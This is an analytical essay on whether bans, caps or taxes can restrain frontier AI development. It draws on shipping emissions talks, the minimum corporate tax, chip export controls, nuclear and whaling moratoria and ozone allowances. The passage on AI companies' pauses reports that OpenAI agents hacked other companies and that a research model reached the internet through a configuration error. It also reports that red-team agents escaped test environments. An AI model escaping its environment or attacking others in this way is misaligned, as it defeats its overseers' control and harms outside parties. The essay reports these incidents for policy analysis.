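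In April 2025 governments approved the draft Net-Zero Framework. It would cover ships over 5,000 gross tons, which produce more than 85 percent of the shipping industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Ships whose fuel was too dirty would have to buy "remedial units", initially priced at $100 or $380 a ton depending on which of two targets they missed. The money would help developing countries adopt cleaner ships.

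Pacific island states wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions, which is close to Weitzman's single price. The draft instead set two targets for every year and included several other numbers to argue about, but its opponents mainly objected to having any compulsory charge.

The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the International Maritime Organization (IMO) Net-Zero Framework. In October 2025 governments voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision on the framework for a year. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, and Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several others opposed it too, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*.

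Countries put off the decision again at the talks that ended on 4 December 2026. Most supported the original design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But the meeting agreed to continue from a weaker text, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The new text would begin with one target instead of two, with its strictness still unspecified. It would also let shipowners invest in decarbonization projects instead of paying into the fund. Shipowners could earn a return on those investments, so a company might profit from missing its target.

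International Maritime Organization negotiations on a carbon price for shipping resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October (MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*). Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. Tuvalu's minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice (WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*).

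This was almost the reverse of Nordhaus's club, since the largest outsider threatened to penalize the members. The charge would have applied to every ship, so opponents could not avoid it by staying out and had a strong reason to stop the others from adopting it.

### The global minimum corporate tax

The 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals has done better. If a tax haven charges less than 15 percent, other governments can collect the difference, so the haven's best response is to collect it itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 percent in 2025, and Ireland, Switzerland and Singapore added top-up taxes. More than 60 countries had implemented the rules by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

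In January 2026 the wider group of countries behind the tax adopted the G7's exemption for American companies, in a "side-by-side" arrangement. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, describe it as treating America's own tax on foreign profits, which is now about 14 percent, as an acceptable substitute.

The American tax differs in letting a company average its taxes across countries. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28 percent and $100 million in a haven that charges nothing. Its average is 14 percent, so it owes Washington almost nothing more. A French company with the same profits would owe $15 million on its haven income. The haven can collect $15 million from each company through its own top-up tax, which limits the American company's advantage. Armitage and Perez think the arrangement may still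 encourage companies to base themselves in the United States.

The minimum tax is now in force with an exemption for American companies. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* reports that in September 2026 the participating governments added the exemption to the standard tax return and published a method for reviewing each other's laws. Those reviews will replace a temporary system in which each government certifies its own laws. The minimum tax could survive without American companies because many other multinationals were left to tax, but an AI tax that exempted American companies would miss most frontier AI development.

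### If the United States slowed down alone

China is the outsider that matters most for a pause on AI training. Many Americans assume that if their companies slowed down, Chinese companies would continue at the same speed and take the lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

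A December 2026 analysis on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, disputes this. It estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American laboratories. The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares models' public release dates. The analysis adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often wait months to release their best models.

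The larger figure relies on estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that the gain from following is larger, because a laboratory a few months behind can also buy the same training data more cheaply, copy published methods and hire people who know what worked.

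If followers learn from the leader's models, slowing the leader also slows its followers. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might not change much. Cutting American computing would also shrink the lead less than it might seem. A sixteenfold advantage in computing is four doublings, so a 13-month lead is about 3.25 months per doubling. On this estimate, American companies could halve their computing and lose about three months of their lead.

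The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has a raw lead over China of four to eight months in AI, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely. It therefore thinks a slowdown by the United States alone could last at most about a year, while one under an international agreement could last years or even decades.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes a September essay by Dario Amodei, who warns that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party that have not slowed "will pull ahead". He wants the democracies to widen their lead before slowing down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that most would always want a little more.

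The two sides disagree more about how far away the limit is than about whether it exists. The estimates are shaky. IFP based its figure for distillation on a few examples, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also argues that the United States has room to slow down, but puts its advantage in computing at nine to one, which is a lead of about ten months at the same rate per doubling. Parrack notes that the argument could fail, for example if China pooled its computing while American companies could not, or if export controls broke down.

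Supporters of a slowdown also want American companies to stop outsiders from distilling their models, which is in some tension with the slowdown itself. The companies are trying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data outsiders harvest by 90 to 99 percent, although ChinaTalk points out that resellers still offer access and that a model's actions when writing code remain visible. If the safeguards work, the American lead grows, but Chinese companies would depend less on American models, so slowing American companies would no longer slow Chinese ones much. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest dividing Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. An American slowdown affects only the second part.

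### Chip export controls

A country needs chips to develop its own AI, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The first rule banned chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia kept the computing speed, slowed the links, and legally sold the new chips as the A800 and H800 until an updated rule banned them in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

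In 2025 the Trump administration began to replace parts of the ban with something close to a tax. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, and in December the administration approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legality of these payments is doubtful. The price mattered little in the end because China in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, although Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* says many of the chips are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong.

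The controls have restricted China's supply but have leaked badly. IFP estimates, according to Mint, that China rents nearly a quarter of its AI computing from data centers abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips. Enforcement has been slow even against a known suspect. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department.

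The new rule on overseas renting may close part of the gap. Tencent's president expects slower training and delayed updates. Moonshot, a smaller Chinese company, usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Nvidia said on 30 November that it had begun to track where its chips are. Congress is also considering the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would permanently stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. But middlemen may rent computing in other countries, such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

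Even if the United States cut off all of China's rented and smuggled computing, the effect on the race would be modest. If IFP's 16-fold figure includes both, the American computing advantage would rise to about 29 to one, which adds a little under three months at 3.25 months per doubling. This is consistent with Ahmed's (2026) estimate, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap could grow to nine months. Export controls could therefore support a slightly longer American slowdown but could not replace an agreement with China.

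### Whether a limit or a tax leaks more

A company moves abroad if the rule costs it more than moving does. Suppose a training run is worth $100 million and moving it costs $30 million. Under a ban, the company leaves, because it keeps $70 million by moving and gets nothing by staying. It would stay and pay a $20 million tax, but it would leave to avoid a $60 million tax. A ban therefore pushes more training abroad than the low taxes now before Congress would, and about as much as a tax high enough to restrain anyone.

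Leakage does more damage under a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. If 14 percent of a carbon cut leaks, 86 percent of the benefit remains, but a pause on a dangerous AI model may achieve only a delay if one developer moves abroad and trains the model there. The same would be true of a tax meant to stop that model.

Governments' options for dealing with leakage depend mostly on what crosses the border. A tax based on where customers are still applies to a company that has moved abroad, and governments could also ban the sale of services from models that break a limit. Neither measure applies to a model that a foreign laboratory trains and uses only in its own country.

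A few suppliers sell chips across borders. A coalition of governments that controlled those suppliers could refuse to sell to outsiders, as nuclear exporters do, or charge a tax at the factory that buyers in every country would pay. Refusing to sell would give outsiders more reason to smuggle chips or build their own factories than a tax would, but a tax would still let them get the chips.

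## How bans and taxes hold up over time

Even if a government can catch cheats and deal with outsiders, its ban or tax may end a few years later because its supporters have lost an election or changed their minds. Several well-known moratoria ended when the participants agreed on milder rules or when one of them withdrew. Australia's carbon charge on large emitters and Canada's carbon charge on consumers both ended after a change of prime minister.

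### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that someone might give a common gut bacterium genes for antibiotic resistance or genes from a cancer virus. Nobody could legally enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have ignored it. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American biomedical research, made similar rules binding on its grantees in 1976 and started to relax them two years later.

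This pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments and everyone expected a decision within months, so a cheater would have gained only a short head start. The temptation to cheat grew as the work became valuable. In 1977 the journal Science reported that San Francisco researchers racing to clone the insulin gene had used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

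In October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for new "gain-of-function" studies that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. This halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. A funding pause is simple to enforce because officials only have to withhold money, but it doesn't bind anyone with another source of funds.

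The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals, but the panel reviewed only a handful. Many Republicans later blamed this kind of research for the Covid-19 pandemic, though nobody has proved the link. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the deadline.

### The whaling moratorium

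The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted in 1982 to cut the commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Its members planned to review the decision by 1990, once scientists had better estimates of whale numbers. Scientists developed a formula for safe catches, which the commission adopted in 1994. But members never agreed on how to inspect the whalers, and many had come to oppose commercial whaling on principle. Changing a limit takes a three-quarters majority, so a halt that was meant to be temporary has lasted four decades without anyone having to renew it.

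The whaling treaty lets a member escape a decision by objecting to it within 90 days. Norway objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling, resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and still legally kills several hundred minke whales a year. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Japan then used a clause that allows whaling for research, and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic program did not qualify as research. In 2018 the whaling commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the commission in 2019.

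Japan's exit from the whaling moratorium did surprisingly little damage. Its whalers gave up the Antarctic and hunted only in Japanese waters, and their yearly catch fell from about 600 whales to about 300. The Japanese now eat so little whale meat that the industry depends on subsidies. Most of the worldwide decline in whaling came before the moratorium, as whales became scarce. By contrast, a government that left an AI moratorium would be returning to an activity that had become more valuable in the meantime.

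### The halt to nuclear tests

The first halt to nuclear tests, from 1958 to 1961, rested on separate announcements by three governments. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume testing, but the Soviet Union resumed first, in September 1961, and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history.

The present halt in nuclear testing has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 tests before then and fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out the later tests, the last of them in 2017. By November 2026, 188 countries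 had signed the treaty, but it can't take effect until nine more countries from a list of 44 ratify it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Until then, the major powers rely on voluntary moratoria.

Nuclear powers have had good reasons to keep their testing moratoria. The United States carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, so it has the most data. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, warned that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States also spends billions of dollars a year on simulations and laboratory experiments that serve many of the same purposes as tests. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023 to match the American position, but has promised not to test as long as the United States doesn't, according to Digi24's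 *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. It also still sends data from its 32 monitoring stations and laboratories to the treaty organization in Vienna.

The halt in nuclear testing is now under unusual strain. In late 2025 Trump threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny it. In 2026 American officials alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) finds the available data inconclusive and points to strong opposition in Congress and among the American public to new tests.

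Robert Floyd, head of the treaty organization's preparatory commission, told Kommersant in November that its network can detect explosions of 500 tons or more anywhere, but will never detect everything down to zero. He feared a "domino effect" if any major power resumed testing. The moratorium could therefore end because one government wrongly believes that another has tested below the detection limit. No country had openly resumed testing by late November 2026. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen that month, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that no arms negotiations have begun.

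### Promises by AI companies

Companies can also voluntarily promise to stop. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Semafor reported that after a February 2026 rewrite, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic broke no contract, because the policy was its own. But the pledge no longer applies when competitors are close, which is when a pause would hurt the company most and when other people would most want one.

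David Manheim (2023) argued in *What's in a Pause?* that a halt by a single company is not credible without assurances from others and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. He also suspected that companies might use a voluntary six-month pause as cover to keep working and only delay releases.

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it meant to release, partly in response to the July incident in which its agents had hacked other companies. OpenAI said its largest planned run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It said it had "incurred great cost", although experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing it used to investigate the hack cost only $4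 million to $15 million.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but disclosed this only on 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

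These pauses probably improved OpenAI's security, but they are weak evidence that a company would stop for longer, since OpenAI decided when to resume and did so before its rivals could gain much. Manheim thinks that a moratorium needs a governing body that can tighten or relax it as the technology changes. The NIH did this for recombinant DNA, but the Whaling Commission has been unable to do it for whaling because its members no longer want the same thing.

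### Two carbon charges that ended

In July 2012 Australia began charging about 350 large emitters A$23 per ton of carbon dioxide. Nearly all of them paid. Economists at the Australian National University estimated that the charge reduced emissions from power stations by 11 to 17 million tons over two years. But Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the 2010 election that her government would not introduce a carbon tax, and the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned to "axe the tax". He won the September 2013 election, and Parliament repealed the charge the following July.

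Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted six years. From April 2019 the federal government taxed fuels in provinces that had no equivalent charge. The rate rose every April, from C$20 a ton to C$80 by 2024, when it added about 18 cents to a liter of gasoline. The government returned about 90 percent of the money to households in quarterly payments that did not depend on how much fuel they used. In the last full year a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120.

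In October 2023 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended the charge on heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces. Other provinces then asked why they should keep paying the charge on natural gas. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, adopted Abbott's slogan and led the polls. Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau in March 2025, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, and British Columbia dropped its own consumer tax, which dated from 2008, on the same day. Carney won the election later that month.

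Carney kept the charge on large industrial emitters. It applies to far fewer payers than the consumer charge did, and drivers don't see it at the pump. A tax on AI developers or data centers would resemble it in both respects, so Canadian drivers' anger at the consumer charge is a poor guide to how voters would react to an AI tax.

### Whether revenue protects a tax

Canadian households received large rebates from the country's carbon tax but did not defend it, though supporters of a tax often expect the people who receive the money to do so. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that many Canadians underestimated their rebates, and that telling them the true amount did not increase their support for the tax.

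Australia had used much of its carbon tax revenue to cut income taxes and raise pensions. Abbott promised to keep these benefits, so voters could get rid of the tax without losing the compensation. He also tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that the previous government had set up along with the tax, but the Senate refused. The bank was lending to identifiable projects and earning a return. Money seems to protect a program better when organized recipients know where it comes from and would lose it if the program ended.

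A tax can also last because the government relies on the revenue. Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 as part of a reform that cut income taxes, and the rate has since risen from about €25 a ton to well over €100. A Swedish government that abolished the tax would have to find the money elsewhere.

Companies that would have to pay a tax can campaign to weaken it. In May 2010 the Australian government proposed a 40 percent tax on large mining profits. Mining companies spent about A$22 million on advertising against it, and the prime minister, Kevin Rudd, lost his job within two months, partly because of the dispute. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a weaker version with the three largest miners. It raised so little that government revenue barely changed when Parliament repealed it in 2014. AI companies are also few and rich, and could fight a tax in the same way.

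Governments that collect revenue from an activity may protect the activity as well as the tax. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years, in yearly amounts that would fall if sales fell. Five years later an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict that it had misled smokers. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, whose offices had recently sued the cigarette companies, asked the judge to lower the bond.

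Suppose that firms use 100 units of computing when there is no tax, and one unit less for every dollar of tax per unit. A tax of $50 leaves 50 units and raises $2,500, the most any rate can raise. A tax of $80 leaves 20 units and raises $1,600. A treasury that depends on the money therefore has an incentive to resist any increase above $50, even if $80 is needed for safety. The 25 percent share that the United States claimed on sales of H200 chips to China created a similar incentive, because the government would earn money only if the chips were exported.

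Unlike a tax, a ban gives up revenue, which is an argument for ending it. Around 1910, alcohol taxes supplied nearly a third of US federal revenue. The government lost most of this money after Prohibition took effect in 1920, and during the Depression supporters of repeal promised to bring it back. Repeal came in December 1933, and alcohol taxes soon supplied about 9 percent of federal revenue. An AI pause would give up much less at first, because AI companies pay little tax now, but the amount would grow as the technology improved.

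### Overhang

While a limit is in force, chipmakers keep improving their chips and researchers keep finding better methods. Developers can't fully use this progress until the limit ends, and this unused progress is called an overhang. Calero argues that an overhang can make a short pause useless or slightly harmful.

His argument depends on what he calls a critical window, a range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones. Safety researchers learn most when they can study models in this range. The aim should therefore be to spend more time in it, and delaying its start does not help.

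Suppose the computing behind the best model, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year. The window opens at 100 times today's level and closes at 1,000 times, so without any restraint developers enter it after two years and leave after three. Five policies give different results:

| Policy | Enter the window | Leave the window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Year 2.0 | Year 3.0 | 12 months |
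| Six-month pause now, with no catching up | Year 2.5 | Year 3.5 | 12 months |
| Two-year pause now, then full catch-up in six months | Year 2.4 | Year 3.0 | 7 months |
| One-year pause from year 2.5, then full catch-up in six months | Year 2.0 | Year 3.7 | 20 months |
| Half speed from year 2 | Year 2.0 | Year 4.0 | 24 months |

The two-year pause does worst because developers rush through the first part of the window while they catch up. Full catch-up is an extreme assumption, and Calero expects developers to make up only part of the lost progress. The one-year pause works well, even with full catch-up, because it starts inside the window. But nobody knows where the window is, so a government can't reliably time a pause, which is Calero's main reason for preferring a slowdown.

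Calero accepts that a pause may be right if danger arrives suddenly, if there are no early warnings, or if researchers need a very long time to prepare. Staying in the window also gives thieves more time to steal the models. A pause before the window could still be worthwhile if governments used it to set up inspections, a benefit that his measure of time inside the window leaves out.

The overhang also makes cheating cheaper. If costs fall by a factor of three a year, a forbidden model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million after three years and $4 million after five.

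The gain from breaking out also grows. In the repeated game described earlier, a government that values next year at 90 percent of this year keeps its promise as long as the first year of cheating is worth no more than 21. If that year is worth 4 at the start and its value triples annually with the overhang, it is worth 12 after one year and 36 after two. A pause that both governments would willingly keep today could therefore collapse within two years, even with the same inspections and penalties. The value of a breakout may grow more slowly than the overhang, and the agreement would then last longer.

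A tax leaves a much smaller overhang than a pause because developers keep using the newest chips and methods, but on a smaller scale. If a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on computing, a 100 percent tax halves the computing it can buy. Ending the tax doubles that amount, whether the tax lasted one year or ten. If growth would otherwise have been tenfold a year, lifting a pause could cause a tenfold jump after one year and a hundredfold jump after two. Repealing a tax is therefore much less dangerous than lifting a pause, which matters because governments often repeal taxes.

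Calero calls this a pressure release valve. But a fixed tax restrains companies less as AI becomes more valuable to them. A $200 million tax would stop a training run worth $150 million but not one worth $1.5 billion.

Governments often let unpopular taxes lose value. The US federal gasoline tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has cut its real value by more than half. A government taxing AI companies would have to keep raising the rate as they got richer, the way Canada raised its carbon tax each April, and each increase would give opponents another chance to attack the tax.

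### When a limit lasts for years

Overhang may shrink if a limit lasts long enough. Calero points out that chipmakers improve their products partly by making large numbers of them, and need big sales to pay for new factories. If a five-year cap on research computing reduced demand for chips, chips would improve more slowly. He is unsure how strong this effect would be. AI companies are short of computing now, so they might buy every available chip even under a cap.

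The effect probably depends on what the limit covers. If a cap applied only to research, companies could still buy chips to serve customers, so chipmakers would lose few sales. Chip progress would slow much more under a ban on most large computing projects, or under the hardwired pause, in which factories stop making chips that can train AI. Researchers could still think of better methods under either, but they would have fewer chips to test them on.

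Nuclear testing gives some support to the idea that overhang fades. The Soviet Union resumed testing with a burst of explosions in 1961, after a halt of less than three years. By its own planning estimates, the United States would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented test after more than thirty years without one, because most of the people who ran the old tests have retired and much of the equipment is gone. But American weapons scientists learned a great deal from simulations during those years, so they might learn more from their first new test than they did from their last one. AI researchers would have a larger advantage of this kind, because they could keep improving their methods on small models that no inspector was watching.

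## Rules that combine limits and taxes

As a technology becomes more valuable, a fixed tax restrains companies less and a fixed cap gives them more reason to cheat. A government could combine the two, so that the tax discourages ordinary use and the cap prevents the worst uses. The United States did this for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Production fell quickly, but smugglers exploited the gaps between the agencies in charge.

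### American controls on ozone-depleting chemicals

In August 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules to halve American production and imports of certain ozone-depleting chemicals through tradable allowances, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. Companies needed allowances to make or import the chemicals and could sell any they didn't use. EPA gave the allowances free to existing producers and importers in proportion to their past market shares (Hammitt 2009, *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). Companies could also swap allowances between similar chemicals, at a rate based on how much ozone each one destroys.

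Congress added an excise tax from 1 January 1990. The tax on a pound of a chemical was a base rate multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor. The factor was 1 for CFC-12, the usual coolant in car air conditioners, and 0.1 for methyl chloroform, a solvent. These base rates come from Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an article published by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS):

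| Year | Base rate per pound |
|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | $1.37 |
| 1992 | $1.67 |
| 1993 | $3.35 |
| 1994 | $4.35 |
| 1995 | $5.35 |
| Each later year | $0.45 more |

Even the first rate was about twice the price of the chemicals, according to ILSR, an American nonprofit. The tax raised $757 million in 1993, of which $629 million was reported by only 197 producers and importers. Dealers who held stocks on 1 January paid the difference between the old rate and the new one, so they gained nothing by stocking up before an increase.

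The tax also covered imported goods made with these chemicals, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up on banning such goods because customs officers couldn't identify them. The IRS instead published a table of how much of each chemical American factories typically used to make each product, and importers paid on that basis unless they could show that their supplier had used less. The tax on electronics cleaned with CFC-113 raised $39.5 million in 1993. The rules were complicated, and the IRS had to correct 391 returns, but the corrections came to only $1.9 million. Such estimates suit a tax better than a ban because a wrong estimate costs an honest importer money but doesn't keep its goods out of the country.

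### Whether the tax or the cap cut production

When a cap and a tax apply to the same product, usually only one of them determines how much firms sell. Suppose a chemical costs $0.70 a pound to make, and customers would pay $1.70 a pound for the quantity that the cap allows. An allowance to sell one pound is then worth $1.00. A tax of $0.60 a pound changes neither the price nor the quantity, but reduces the value of an allowance to $0.40. A tax of $1.37 raises the price to $2.07. Customers then buy less than the cap allows, so the allowances become worthless.

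Boroshok reports that some people thought the US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals raised prices enough to cut use further than the Montreal Protocol required. Others saw it as a tax on windfall profits, since the Protocol's cap would have raised prices anyway and producers would have kept the gain without the tax. Hammitt says Congress imposed the tax partly to capture that gain.

Hoerner concludes that the tax helped cut production well beyond what the Protocol and its 1990 revision required. If so, the tax constrained production more than the cap did for at least part of the time. But some of the extra cuts had other causes. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set a stricter interim timetable than the Protocol, and President George H. W. Bush announced an even faster phaseout in February 1992. Companies that expected a ban also had reason to switch early. The tax probably mattered most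 in the first few years, while the cap still allowed substantial production.

The allowance system was cheap to run because there were few producers. EPA estimated that it needed four officials and cost companies $2.4 million a year in paperwork. Separate rules for each use of the chemicals would have needed 32 officials and cost companies $300 million.

According to *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (Pasfield and Paeffgen 2013), EPA carefully checked the companies that held allowances but was largely unaware of importers that had none. Customs officers knew who was importing the chemicals but didn't know about the phaseout. This began to change when a customs inspector in the Miami area had her car's air conditioning repaired and learned of the restrictions. She was alarmed by how much was coming in and contacted EPA. By then, smugglers had imported hundreds of thousands of pounds.

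Once officers were looking for smugglers, the smugglers had more use for exemptions. Imports of recycled chemicals did not count toward EPA's limits, so smugglers labeled new chemicals as recycled. In 1997 virtually all American imports of the firefighting chemical Halon 1301 from China were labeled as recycled, although China's only plant for recycling it could not have produced that much.

Pasfield and Paeffgen say the tax made smuggling more profitable than the cap alone did. In the example above, that depends on the tax rate. A smuggler who pays $0.70 a pound and sells at the market price gains $1.00 a pound under the cap alone or with a $0.60 tax added, and $1.37 with a $1.37 tax. A tax therefore makes smuggling more profitable only when it is high enough to reduce sales below the cap.

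Smuggled chemicals also kept prices down. Congress had hoped drivers would convert their air conditioners to use a safer coolant, but a conversion cost about $250 and refilling with CFC-12 was cheaper. By the time the price of CFC-12 rose, most drivers had bought new cars that didn't need it.

### Cap-and-trade and price ceilings

The ozone allowances were an early form of cap-and-trade, in which the government sets a total limit, gives away or auctions allowances that add up to it, and lets companies trade them. Suppose two companies must each cut 10 tons of pollution, and avoiding a ton costs one company $10 and the other $40. If each makes its own cuts, the total cost is $500. If the first company cuts 20 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second, the same reduction costs $200. The government only has to compare each company's emissions with the allowances it holds, without knowing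 either company's costs.

Under a cap-and-trade program, the price of allowances can rise sharply if cuts turn out to be harder than expected. In a study of carbon policy, the Congressional Budget Office therefore compared a tax and an ordinary cap-and-trade program with a modified program that limits the cost. Such a program usually has a price ceiling, a fixed price at which the government sells extra allowances to anyone who wants them. The program works as a cap until the price of allowances reaches the ceiling, and then works as a tax.

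In theory, combining a limit with a tax can do better than either alone. In the earlier example from Weitzman's model, marginal cost rises with a slope of 2 and is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below the estimate. If marginal benefit falls with a slope of 2, a tax and a limit do equally well, and each yields an average net benefit 0.5 below the ideal. The ideal is half a unit less restraint than planned if costs are high and half a unit more if they are low. The government can achieve this by setting the cap half a unit stricter than planned and adding a price ceiling 1 above the planned tax. The match is exact only because the example has two possible costs, but the advantage holds more generally.

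A price ceiling also makes a cap easier to enforce. If a company can always buy allowances for $50 a ton, it can't gain more than that by hiding emissions. If inspectors catch one cheater in five, a total charge of $250 a ton is enough to deter cheating. Without the ceiling, the necessary penalty rises with the price of allowances, which nobody knows in advance.

Companies can exceed the cap by paying, which is acceptable for carbon emissions but not for a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system.

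An ordinary tax on top of a cap can also fail to reduce the total. In 2013 Britain began charging its power stations an extra carbon tax while they were still in the European Union's emissions trading scheme. The stations burned less coal, but polluters elsewhere in Europe could use the allowances they no longer needed. The EU later began withdrawing some surplus allowances, which reduced the problem.

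### Why computing allowances are harder to trade

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever someone emits it, so it doesn't matter who ends up with an emissions allowance. Calero rejects trading allowances for AI because an operation used for frontier research isn't equivalent to one used by a startup.

Suppose ten companies each receive allowances for 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If nine sell theirs to the tenth, the leading AI developer, the total stays at 10²⁷ FLOP, but the leader can do a training run ten times as large as before. Like a tax, trading leaves the activity to whoever will pay the most for it, and in AI that may also be whoever creates the most danger.

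EPA could weight chemicals because chemists could measure how much ozone a pound of each one destroys. Regulators could try to weight computing the same way, but nobody can calculate the danger of an operation before knowing what the model will do.

Allowance programs also often let companies save unused allowances for later years. In carbon programs, this encourages early emissions cuts. But an AI company could save allowances for five years and use them all on one training run, creating an overhang that the rules allow. Allowances for frontier computing would therefore need limits on both trading and saving, which would make them much like an ordinary cap on each company.

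### Calero's tax below a cap

Calero proposes a hard cap on each company's yearly research computing, a progressive tax on amounts below it, and a separate cap on any single training run. Unlike under a price ceiling, a company could never exceed the cap by paying more. The cap on training runs would take effect at once, while the cap on research computing would slow the discovery of better methods over a longer period.

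He sets no rates, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP costs $50 million and the yearly cap is 10²⁷:

| Research computing in the year | Tax on each extra 10²⁶ FLOP | Total tax at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $0 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ | $25 million | $100 million |
| 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $100 million | $500 million |
| Above 10²⁷ | Forbidden | – |

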